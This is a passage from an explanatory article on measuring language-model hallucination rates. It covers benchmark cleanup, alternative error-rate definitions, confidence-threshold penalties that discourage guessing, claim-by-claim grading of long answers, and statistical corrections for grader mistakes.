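| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 |

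Most of the cuts were made for reasons other than wrong answers. Ambiguity and conflicting sources account for 145 questions, or 12% of those left at that stage. OpenAI's estimate was 3%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Haas and colleagues, when choosing among similar questions, favoured ones that three leading models had all got wrong. All three models are very likely to be marked wrong on a question with a faulty reference answer, so selecting hard questions also raises the share of faulty ones. A benchmark that selects questions by model failure therefore needs its answer key checked again afterwards.

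Haas and colleagues also loosened the grading of numerical answers, which originally had to match the reference to the last significant figure. For example, the reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282. An answer of 8,333 was wrong under the old rule, but the new reference accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. The margin is about 1% for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, while small counts still need an exact match. This change alone raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

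The new instructions also change the grade for replies that list several candidates. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, the reply "either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia" is incorrect under the original instructions but "not attempted" under the new ones, because it never settles on one option. A hedged reply that does commit to a wrong answer is still incorrect. The new grader can therefore mark a smaller share of the same replies wrong.

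Overall scores hardly changed, because cleaning made the test easier and the last filter made it harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score was 55.6, compared with 55.1 on the original. The new set is probably more trustworthy for ranking models, but it still uses the F-score, which can be nearly the same for models with very different error rates. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.3 and 28.2, although Claude Opus 4 was wrong on about 16% of all questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 69%. All of these results are closed-book, since models with search tools get nearly everything right.

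Another successor, FACTS Parametric, starts from questions that many users have shown interest in. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), every answer must also appear in Wikipedia, so it was probably in the models' training data. The developers then keep only the questions that are difficult for models, which makes the set less representative of ordinary use.

### Three error rates from one test

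For a test of N questions, with c right answers and i wrong ones, the three error rates introduced earlier have these formulas:

- Share wrong = i / N
- Wrong when attempted = i / (c + i)
- Wrong when not right = i / (N − c)

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports results on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's closed-book test of expert knowledge. Sonnet 5 answered 46.9% of the questions correctly and 26.5% incorrectly, and declined 26.6%. Claude Mythos 5, a larger Anthropic model, answered 20.9% incorrectly and declined 5.7%, which leaves 73.4% answered correctly.

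| Measure | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share wrong | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Wrong when attempted | 26.5 / 73.4 = 36.1% | 20.9 / 94.3 = 22.2% |
| Wrong when not right | 26.5 / 53.1 = 49.9% | 20.9 / 26.6 = 78.6% |

Sonnet 5's single run gives an error rate of 26.5%, 36.1% or 49.9%, depending on the divisor. The divisor also determines which of the two models ranks better. Mythos 5 gives fewer wrong answers, and a larger share of the answers it gives are correct. But when it doesn't answer correctly, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining, while Sonnet 5 does so about half the time. Anthropic calls the share of questions answered wrong "the most direct measure of factual hallucination", and Mythos 5 does better on it. Artificial Analysis gives the name "hallucination rate" to the last row of the table, where Sonnet 5 does better.

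### AA-Omniscience and its net score

The first version of AA-Omniscience, from November 2025, covers 42 topics, including tax law and Python libraries. Software built on GPT-5 writes the questions from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources. Jackson and colleagues ask each model to give only the answer and tell it that admitting it doesn't know is better than getting the answer wrong. Another model grades the reply.

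The main result is a net score, originally called the Omniscience Index:

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The score runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions and partial answers count as zero. A model that scores zero gave as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test came out, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

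In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it than on the original, which the company attributes to the change in questions. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and the Sonnet 5 results above use the original. The company published only a tenth of the original questions, to stop developers from training on the full set. Across 86 models, average net scores on the public and private questions in version 1.1 differ by only 0.2 points, so there is no general sign that training on the public questions has inflated scores.

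The results page highlights the leaders on each measure but doesn't list the share of questions answered wrong, which readers can calculate from the accuracy and net score. Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest setting has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model gets about 68 − 46 = 22 questions in 100 wrong. It fails to get 32 in 100 right, so its hallucination rate is 22 / 32, or about 69%. Because the published numbers are rounded, the exact rate could be anywhere from 65% to 73%.

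Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its "high" setting, has the top net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If A is its accuracy as a fraction, then

A − 0.11 × (1 − A) = 0.54

This gives an accuracy of about 59%. The remaining 41 questions in 100, multiplied by 11%, give about 5 wrong answers.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
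| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

(Gemini's row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

### Which figure suits which decision

A company can use the share of questions a model answers wrong to forecast how many false answers it will get. With 10,000 questions a month as hard as these, it can expect roughly 2,200 from Fable 5.1 and 460 from Gemini 4 Carbon. The accuracy of the forecast depends on how closely the company's questions resemble the test's.

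For a reader deciding whether to trust an answer, the relevant measure is the wrong-when-attempted rate, the share of attempted answers that are wrong, because it excludes questions the model didn't answer. This rate is about 24% for Fable 5.1 and 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

The wrong-when-not-right rate helps developers train a model not to guess. Jackson and colleagues also suggest choosing models with a low rate for systems that can look things up, since a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can pass the question to a search tool. The rate is a poor basis for choosing a model to answer from memory. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to about 22%.

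Choosing between two models also requires a judgement about how bad an error is. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. By that measure Gemini 4 Carbon is better than Fable 5.1, because it gives about 17 fewer wrong answers and only about 9 fewer right ones. The two would score equally if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 0.54 of the credit for a right one. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might subtract only half a point for each error. Fable 5.1 would then score 57 and Gemini about 56, which is a tie given the rounding. A quiz team might therefore prefer Fable 5.1, but a law firm should prefer Gemini because errors do more harm in legal work.

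### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues support the claim that most tests encourage guessing with a short proof that abstaining is never the best response to right-or-wrong grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when uncertain and the other always guesses, the guesser will score higher, so developers who select models by these scores will tend to select guessers. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version in May 2026 under a title that states this part of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues).

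OpenAI illustrates the problem with ranking models by accuracy alone using the SimpleQA results of two small reasoning models. The older o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75% and declined 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and declined 52%. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave only two more right answers per 100 questions and 49 more wrong ones. Subtracting a twentieth of a point for each error would reverse the order.

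The comparison shows that models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. It doesn't show that scoring caused the difference, since the two models differ in other ways. OpenAI's example may also understate how much accuracy a model loses by being cautious. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini was right on about 17% of questions and o4-mini on 23%, a gap of six points rather than the two in OpenAI's example. GPT-5 Mini was still wrong far less often, on 23% of questions compared with 74%.

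### A penalty at a stated confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the penalty in the question. Each question tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a number such as 75%. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

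Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into q − t, so the expected score is positive exactly when q is greater than t. A model therefore gets the highest expected score by following the instruction.

Suppose a model is 60% sure that the lighthouse at Tarn Head opened in May 1934.

| Stated confidence, t | Penalty for an error | Expected score from answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |
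| 50% | 1 | +0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would correspond to a threshold of about 67%.)

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea that some American and Indian entrance exams have used. The AA-Omniscience net score is equivalent to setting t = 50%. Kalai and colleagues add that test instructions should state the threshold, and that mainstream tests, including those for skills such as programming, should score this way. They argue that a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh hundreds of popular ones that reward guessing.

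The scores below apply the penalties to published results and show how much the threshold matters. They are per 100 questions and are comparable only within a pair, because the two pairs come from different tests.

| Model | t = 0% | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (SimpleQA) | 24 | −51 | −201 | −651 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (SimpleQA) | 22 | −4 | −56 | −212 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (AA-Omniscience v1.1) | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
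| Gemini 4 Carbon (AA-Omniscience v1.1) | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |

These numbers are unfair to the models in one respect, because the models weren't told they would lose 3 or 9 points for an error. They might have abstained more often if they had been. This is a good argument for stating the threshold. Otherwise, developers have to guess how cautious to make a model, and no single level of caution suits every test. If the threshold is stated, the same model can answer more readily at 50% than at 90%.

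Kalai and colleagues call this ability *behavioural calibration*. A tester can check it by asking the same questions at several thresholds. At t = 75%, the wrong-when-attempted rate should be no higher than 25%. The model doesn't have to state a percentage, so the check avoids the overconfident numbers that Wei and colleagues found.

### Objections to the penalty

One objection is that t is arbitrary, since a pharmacist may want 99% confidence while someone settling a pub argument may accept 40%. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in real use, but they consider this impractical because that penalty varies with the problem and the user. They argue that stating a threshold still allows objective grading, even if the tester picks it at random, because every model is given the rules.

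That reply addresses fairness but not rankings. Whoever runs a leaderboard has to choose a threshold or average over several, and the choice can determine which model ranks first. In the results above, Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon at thresholds below about 35% and lower at thresholds above that. It is therefore sensible to publish results at several thresholds so that readers can use the one closest to their needs.

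The reply also assumes that models can adjust to a threshold, which Kalai and colleagues leave as an open question. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that models trained by an earlier method, with the target in the prompt, did not behave differently at different targets. It also reports that models trained with its own method, RLEC, do adapt their decisions. The objection about arbitrary thresholds becomes much weaker if other groups can reproduce this result. Otherwise, stating t in the prompt may change the score without changing what the model does.

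A more practical worry is that penalties will produce models that refuse too much. A model that declined every question would have a net score of zero, which would have put it fourth out of 36 in the original AA-Omniscience results. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and note that no real model came close to declining everything, since the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. Ranking such a model above those with negative scores also makes sense if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, because a model with a negative score is then worse than no model.

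A penalised score of zero doesn't show whether the model is unable to answer the questions or is declining ones it could answer correctly. Testers should therefore always report accuracy next to any penalised score. They can also check for excessive caution directly by repeating the test at t = 0, where the model should always answer. If more than three-quarters of its answers to the questions it declined at t = 75% are then right, it was too cautious.

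A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model reliably abstains on the questions it would get wrong, either. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 left 64.5% of the questions unattempted, yet Haas and colleagues found that 46% of the answers it gave were wrong.

Hedged answers are the hardest problem for the penalty because the formula does not account for them. SimpleQA ignores the hedge, so a reply that gives the right names and adds "I'm not sure and would have to double check" earns full credit. With t = 90%, the wrong answer "possibly October 1951, but please check" would lose 9 points, the same as a flat "October 1951". A developer who trains for the score therefore has no reason to preserve the hedge, even though a user would find it helpful.

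AA-Omniscience is lenient towards a reply that pairs a disclaimer with two candidate answers, but extending that leniency to a disclaimer with only one would let a model give the user a guess without risking its score. SimpleQA Verified prevents this by grading whichever answer the reply settles on, though a wrong guess then receives the full penalty even if it is hedged.

Kalai and colleagues note that models can also express doubt by leaving out details or asking a question back, and that explicit percentages often sound unnatural, but their method covers only the decision to answer or abstain. Developers could instead train a model to attach a calibrated confidence score to each answer, but as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* points out, this requires a separate rule for turning the confidence score into a decision. Until graders can handle degrees of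 doubt, a tester who uses the penalty should publish the test score both with and without hedged errors.

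## Scoring long answers claim by claim and correcting for grader mistakes

A reference answer such as "May 1934" is enough to grade a short reply, but not a full page about the lighthouse, which might contain forty statements. Researchers grade long answers by splitting them into claims and checking each one, usually with a language model as the grader. The resulting hallucination rate per claim depends on how the grader splits the text and how often the grader is wrong.

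### From a paragraph to a percentage

Suppose a model writes the following about Tarn Head.

> The Tarn Head lighthouse opened in May 1934. It is 31 metres high and has an electric lamp. Its designer was Thomas Rudd, who later designed the harbour wall. The last keeper left in 1991. It is the loveliest light on the coast.

Grading it takes six steps.

1. Split the answer into claims. The second sentence contains two, one about the height and one about the lamp. The whole paragraph contains seven.
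2. Make each claim understandable alone. "Who later designed the harbour wall" becomes "Thomas Rudd designed the harbour wall at Tarn Head".
3. Drop what nobody can check. "The loveliest light on the coast" is an opinion, so six claims remain.
4. Find evidence for each claim, either on the web or in a fixed collection. Here the evidence is the harbour authority's history.
5. Give a verdict. The history confirms the opening date, the height and the lamp. It names a different designer and has the last keeper leaving in 1988. It has nothing on who designed the wall.
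6. Aggregate. Three claims are supported, two are contradicted and one is unsettled. The error rate is 33% if the unsettled claim counts as acceptable, 50% if it counts as an error and 40% if the grader leaves it out.

The hallucination rate depends partly on how finely the grader splits the text into claims. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticise an earlier grader, SAFE, for producing overlapping claims. SAFE extracted four claims from a text about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, and one of them was only that Longwood House is a place. If a grader added four trivially true claims like that to the Tarn Head paragraph, the two contradicted claims would be 20% of the total instead of 33%.

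Song and colleagues' method extracts only verifiable claims about events or states. It extracted about two such claims per sentence from biographies and almost none from short stories. Three raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons, but Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its last step, which discards irrelevant claims.

How a grader searches for evidence also matters. In *JointCQ*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a search query for each claim. When they used the claims themselves as queries, the detector's score, which combines missed errors and false alarms, fell by almost five points out of 100. *FactAlign* (2024) reports that replacing Google with Wikipedia had little effect on SAFE. The correlation between the two versions was 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for the number of unsupported claims. These figures don't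 show that the two versions give the same rate, because two graders can correlate well even if one always finds twice as many errors.

The measured hallucination rate can depend heavily on how unsettled claims are counted. Song and colleagues asked people to judge 320 claims using up to ten search results for each. The judges found 55% supported and less than 3% contradicted, and they couldn't settle the remaining 42%. Some of those claims were too vague, such as one about an unnamed "systematic review". For others, the search results didn't connect the parts of the claim. Song and colleagues count both contradicted and unsettled claims as "unsupported", which gives a failure rate of 45%. *JointCQ* treats unverifiable claims as free of hallucination, and by that rule the same verdicts would give a rate of about 3%.

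### FActScore and the trouble with precision

Claim-by-claim grading became a standard method with *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which tested three systems on writing biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A model drafted a list of claims from each biography and annotators corrected it. Fact-checkers then marked each claim as supported by Wikipedia, unsupported or irrelevant. The score is the percentage of supported claims in each biography, averaged across biographies. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

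Subtracting a FActScore from 100 doesn't give a hallucination rate, because the published figures show that irrelevant claims count against the score as well as unsupported ones. For PerplexityAI the result would be 28.5%, but only about 12% of its claims were unsupported. The other 16% were irrelevant, often because the system had copied text about something else from its search results. "Irrelevant" also covers claims that depend on an earlier error. If a biography wrongly puts a singer in a television programme, the statement that the programme is a television programme is true but irrelevant to her biography.

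A tester also has to report whether they averaged the error rate over answers or calculated it over all the claims together. Suppose one answer has two claims, one of them false, and another has 48 claims, all true. The average of the two answers' error rates is 25%, but only 2% of the 50 claims are false.

FActScore assumes that whether the source supports a claim is beyond dispute, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates these assumptions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia fit them fairly well, and two fact-checkers agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. They disagreed mostly about whether the source supported the claim. For example, it is debatable whether Wikipedia supports calling Gerhard Fischer an inventor, because his article is titled "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)"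 but the metal detector he was famous for already existed. The assumption that all claims matter equally is harder to defend outside biographies, because a wrong drug dose would count the same as a wrong middle name.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore measures only *precision*, the share of claims that are right. A model could get a perfect score by writing only that Tarn Head has a lighthouse. The score also excludes refusals, and ChatGPT declined about 14% of the requests. Nor does precision reflect how many claims a model makes. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision in a later set of biographies, but GPT-4 made about 61 claims per answer and ChatGPT 37. Min and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the refusal rate and the average number of claims with the score.

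### SAFE, LongFact and F1@K

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced a score that also rewards length. It came with LongFact, a set of GPT-4-written prompts on 38 topics, and SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE uses a language model to split an answer into claims, rewrite vague references and discard irrelevant claims, and then checks the remaining claims against Google results. This procedure is slow, and Song and colleagues report that 100 claims took 35 minutes with GPT-4 when processed one at a time. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is an attempt to speed up their version of the procedure.

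The new score is called F1@K. If an answer has n claims, S of them supported, then

- precision P = S / n
- recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. Suppose K is 6. The Tarn Head paragraph has 50% precision and 50% recall, so it scores 50%. A reply that gives only the opening date has 100% precision but 17% recall, so it scores 29%. If K is 1, the short reply scores 100% and the paragraph scores 67%.

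Published results show the same sensitivity to K. Bang and colleagues cite LongFact results in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored 73.5 at K = 64, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0. At K = 178, GPT-4 Turbo's score dropped to 66.4.

LongFact bases K on the length that people prefer. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all the models' responses on a topic. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses GPT-5 as the grader, sets it to the median number of supported claims. Using a median makes each model's score depend on the other models in the comparison. If a tester adds several long-winded models, K rises and the concise models score lower even though their answers are the same.

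Recall in F1@K also measures only quantity. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it. Such a biography could contain only true claims, and enough of them for full recall, yet leave out how she became queen. F1@K is useful for ranking models that write at different lengths, but calculating a hallucination rate requires the counts of false and unsettled claims.

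### From claims to answers

People usually want to know how often a whole answer contains an error. The calculation that turned 1% of claims into 26% of answers works for any error rate per claim, r, and any number of claims per answer, n, as long as errors are independent:

share of answers with an error = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At 1% per claim and 20 claims per answer, 18% of answers contain at least one error.

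| Errors per claim | 5 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% |

Assuming that errors are independent is unrealistic, because they tend to cluster. Min and colleagues found that precision was lower in the later parts of biographies for all three systems. They suggest this happens because early errors lead to later ones, and because biographies open with facts, such as nationality, that are common in training data.

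Clustering concentrates the same number of errors in fewer answers. If m is the average number of errors in the answers that have any, then, however the errors are distributed,

share of answers with an error = n × r / m

If each answer makes 20 claims and 1% of all claims are wrong, answers contain 0.2 errors on average. If each flawed answer has two errors, 10% of answers are flawed, and if each has four, 5% are. From the claim error rate alone, we can tell only that the share of flawed answers is between 1%, if every claim in a flawed answer is wrong, and 20%, if no answer has more than one error.

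Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, found 49 remaining errors in 1,920 answers that software had checked and revised. These errors were in only 32 answers. If the errors had occurred independently, they would have affected about 48.

Testers can avoid the conversion by counting flawed answers directly, but grader mistakes then distort the result more. *JointCQ* marks a whole answer as hallucinated if it contains one bad claim. If a grader using this rule wrongly flags 5% of true claims, with each mistake independent of the others, it will flag 64% of flawless answers with 20 claims.

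### How graders go wrong

Some grader mistakes come from the instructions. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) studied 900 answers that three small open models gave to 300 questions from popular tests. One person labelled every answer, checking it against the reference answer and then, if necessary, outside sources. An answer could include true details that weren't in the reference, but a single false detail made it a hallucination. By this standard, 45% of the answers were hallucinated.

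A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers. The two had a *kappa* of 0.81, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Seven language models then graded the same answers under different instructions. One version focused on whether the reference supported the answer. Another focused on whether the answer was factually correct, and distinguished information that contradicts the reference from information that is merely absent from it. The rates below come from adding up the published error counts for four of the graders.

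| Grader | Instructions | Answers flagged | Hallucinated answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Support | 86% | 99% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | Correctness | 48% | 88% | 15% |
| GPT-5-mini | Support | 71% | 96% | 51% |
| GPT-5-mini | Correctness | 44% | 84% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Support | 49% | 89% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correctness | 44% | 86% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B | Support | 57% | 73% | 43% |
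| Llama-3-8B | Correctness | 19% | 35% | 5% |

With GPT-5.4 as the grader, the same 900 answers have a hallucination rate of 86% or 48%, depending on the instructions. Under the support instructions, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of one model's 147 correct answers. Valjakka and colleagues also tried longer support instructions and shorter correctness instructions. Neither change made a detectable difference, so the gap came from the criterion rather than the amount of detail in the instructions. When they removed the extra details from answers, the share of correct answers that a grader wrongly flagged fell from 53% to 23%.

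These are mistakes only if the test is meant to measure factual correctness. Someone testing faithfulness to a document might want many of the same flags. The study also covers short questions and fairly weak models, so its rates don't apply to long answers from current models. But it shows that a more capable model isn't necessarily a better grader. GPT-5.4 did far worse than Claude Opus 4.7 under the support instructions and about as well under the others.

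Graders also make mistakes when the criterion is clear. Masimov and colleagues wrote 160 questions about four European heart guidelines, and GPT-5.4 answered them from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and compared them with passages from the guidelines. The team used four retrieval methods and ran each three times, for a total of 1,920 answers. They then audited all 606 claims the grader flagged at its first check.

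| Result of the audit | Flagged claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guidelines | 284 | 47% |
| The grader was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| The claim was correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different edition of the guidelines | 37 | 6% |

The share of flags that were true hallucinations ranged from 45% to 51% across the retrieval methods. The exact figure is uncertain because one doctor did all the clinical review, and she confirmed the claims labelled as hallucinations but apparently not those labelled as grader mistakes. GPT-5.4, the team's second grader, also rejected 113 of the 235 claims labelled as grader mistakes. If the audit was wrong about all 113, the true share would be about 66%.

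The audit of flagged claims can't show what the grader missed, so the doctor also reviewed 100 claims that the grader had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and found five errors. One was a threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. The sample deliberately included extra claims that the second grader disputed, so Masimov and colleagues weighted the result and got a miss rate of 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

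If 3.2% of the 14,274 claims the grader accepted were wrong, it missed about 450 errors, more than the 284 it caught. Together these give a true error rate of about 5% of all claims, with a range of 2.5% to 8.4% from the uncertainty in the 3.2% estimate alone. The grader flagged 4.1% of claims, so its overall rate was roughly right, even though about half its flags were wrong and it probably missed most of the errors.

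Masimov and colleagues report that after revision only 1.7% of answers contained a genuine error. That figure covers only claims the grader still rejected in the final answers, so it leaves out errors the grader had accepted. At the first check, the grader accepted about one error for every four answers, and most of these presumably survived revision. The revisions also introduced 17 of the 49 remaining errors.

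Min and colleagues saw mistakes cancel out in the same way when they automated FActScore, but not for every system they graded. ChatGPT was a more accurate grader of individual claims than a smaller model based on LLaMA, but it tended to accept unsupported claims. It therefore scored its own biographies at 65.1%, while human fact-checkers scored them at 58.3%. The best LLaMA-based method gave 58.7%, because its errors in the two directions nearly balanced. Its errors didn't balance on PerplexityAI's biographies, and its score for them was almost ten points too low.

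### Correcting the flagged rate

If a tester knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, it is possible to correct the rate. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of false claims that the grader flags. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of true claims that it flags. If r is the true share of false claims, then

flagged rate = d × r + f × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives the correction:

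true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a grader detects 85% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. It flags 12% of one model's claims and 6% of another's.

| Claims flagged | True rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | (12 − 5) / (85 − 5) = 8.75% | 62% |
| 6% | (6 − 5) / (85 − 5) = 1.25% | 18% |

The second model has half as many flagged claims, but its true error rate is a seventh of the first model's. A grader with a fixed false-alarm rate therefore understates how much better an accurate model is. Most of the grader's flags on the second model are wrong, so a low proportion of correct flags doesn't necessarily mean the grader has got worse.

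At low error rates, the estimate depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, f. If f is really 4%, the second model's true error rate is 2.5%, twice the estimated 1.25%. If f is 6%, the true rate is zero. The detection rate matters much less. Lowering it from 85% to 75% raises the estimate only from 1.25% to 1.4%. If the flagged rate is below f, the estimate is negative, which means that f is wrong for these claims or the sample is too small.

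A grader's overall agreement with people can't replace d and f. OpenAI's 75% agreement figure for its GPT-5 grader, for example, doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. If 5% of claims are false, a grader that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human checker 95% of the time, even though its detection rate is zero.

The two rates also have to be measured on text like the text being scored. In Valjakka and colleagues' counts, GPT-5-mini with the correctness instructions had a detection rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 7% on answers from Llama and Gemma, two of the three models tested. It flagged 54% of the answers from the third, Mistral, and correcting that figure with the Llama and Gemma rates gives 61%. The person who labelled the answers found 51%, so the correction made the estimate worse. The grader's false-alarm rate on Mistral's answers was 22%, three times as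 high as on the others. A tester who compares several models should therefore measure d and f separately for each one.

### The precision-and-recall correction

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, use a different correction:

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

Precision is the share of the grader's flags that are correct, and recall is another name for the detection rate. Multiplying the flagged share of claims by precision removes false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back missed errors. For the model with 12% of its claims flagged, this gives 12% × 62% / 85%, which is 8.75% again.

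The two corrections agree only if the precision was measured on text with the same error rate as the text being scored. Precision falls as errors get rarer, because the grader catches fewer false claims but still flags about as many true ones by mistake. If the tester reused the 62% for the second model, the estimate would be 6% × 62% / 85%, or about 4.4%, when the true rate is 1.25%. The formula based on detection and false alarms avoids this problem as long as d and f stay the same.

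Obaid ul Islam and colleagues applied their correction to eleven small open models in 30 languages. GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions from Wikipedia articles, the models answered them, and a trained detector compared the answers with the articles. The researchers counted hallucinated tokens (words or fragments of words) rather than claims. Each model's average rate across languages was between 7% and 12%. Rates for individual languages ranged from 5.8% for Sindhi to 16.8% for Hebrew. Languages with longer answers had more hallucinated tokens but not a higher rate.

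The researchers measured the detector's precision and recall on a separate set of answers into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. For most languages, the answer key was GPT-4's record of the errors it had inserted. People also labelled the texts in five languages, and the hallucination rates calculated from the two sets of labels correlated at 0.83. For Llama's answers in Arabic, for example, the two rates were 9.2% and 10.2%.

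This is reassuring about GPT-4's labels, but the people labelled the same altered texts. Those texts probably contain more errors than ordinary answers do. If so, the precision is too high for ordinary answers, and so are the corrected rates. Inserted errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones, which would make the recall too high and the corrected rates too low. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues acknowledge that inserted errors may not match natural ones, although their annotators thought fewer than half of them were unlikely to fool a reader. Without labels on the models' own answers, it isn't clear which effect is larger, so the 7% to 12% is a rough estimate.

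### Auditing a grader

Before relying on an automatic grader, a tester should have people review a random sample of the answers it will grade. The reviewers should label both the claims the grader flagged and the claims it accepted, without seeing its verdicts. They should also read the original answers for claims the grader never extracted, since it couldn't have checked those.

If errors are rare, a random sample will contain very few of them. The tester can then sample flagged and accepted claims separately and combine the results:

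true rate = flagged share × errors among flagged claims + accepted share × errors among accepted claims

For the cardiology answers, this is 4.1% × 47% + 95.9% × 3.2%, or about 5%. A second grader can help find the missed errors. In Masimov and colleagues' sample, three of the eleven accepted claims that the second grader disputed were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. But if the sample includes extra disputed claims, they need a smaller weight in the total. Without weighting, the five errors in 100 claims would have suggested a miss rate of 5% instead of 3.2%.

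At least two people should label part of the sample independently, because their agreement limits what the audit can show. When Song and colleagues had three people judge the same 50 claims, all three agreed on 82%. If two careful people disagree about one claim in ten, a measured false-alarm rate of 5% may reflect the labels more than the grader. Kappa is useful here because it corrects for chance agreement, which is common when most claims are true. If kappa is low, the definition probably needs rewriting before anyone labels more claims.

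The sample also has to be large enough, particularly for estimating the false-alarm rate. Suppose the grader flags 20 of 400 claims that people have confirmed are true. The false-alarm rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%. Across that interval, the corrected rate for the model with 12% of its claims flagged ranges from 5.7% to 10.6%. For the model with 6% flagged, it ranges from zero to 3.3%, a range too wide to support a claim that its error rate is about 1%.

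Even these intervals are too narrow if the 400 claims come from a small number of answers. Ordinary formulas treat every claim as an independent piece of evidence, but claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. If each answer has n claims and the correlation between two claims from the same answer is ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Suppose a tester checks 50 answers with 20 claims each and finds that 5% of the 1,000 claims are false. If the claims are independent, the margin of error is 1.4 percentage points. A correlation of just 0.1 between claims in the same answer multiplies the variance by 2.9 and widens the margin to 2.3 points, the same as for about 345 independent claims.

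Testers usually allow for the correlation with the *bootstrap*, which doesn't require knowing its size. Software draws 50 answers at random from the original 50, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the claims from each drawn answer and recalculates the rate. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. If the rate includes a correction for grader mistakes, the software should also redraw the audit sample and recalculate d and f each time.

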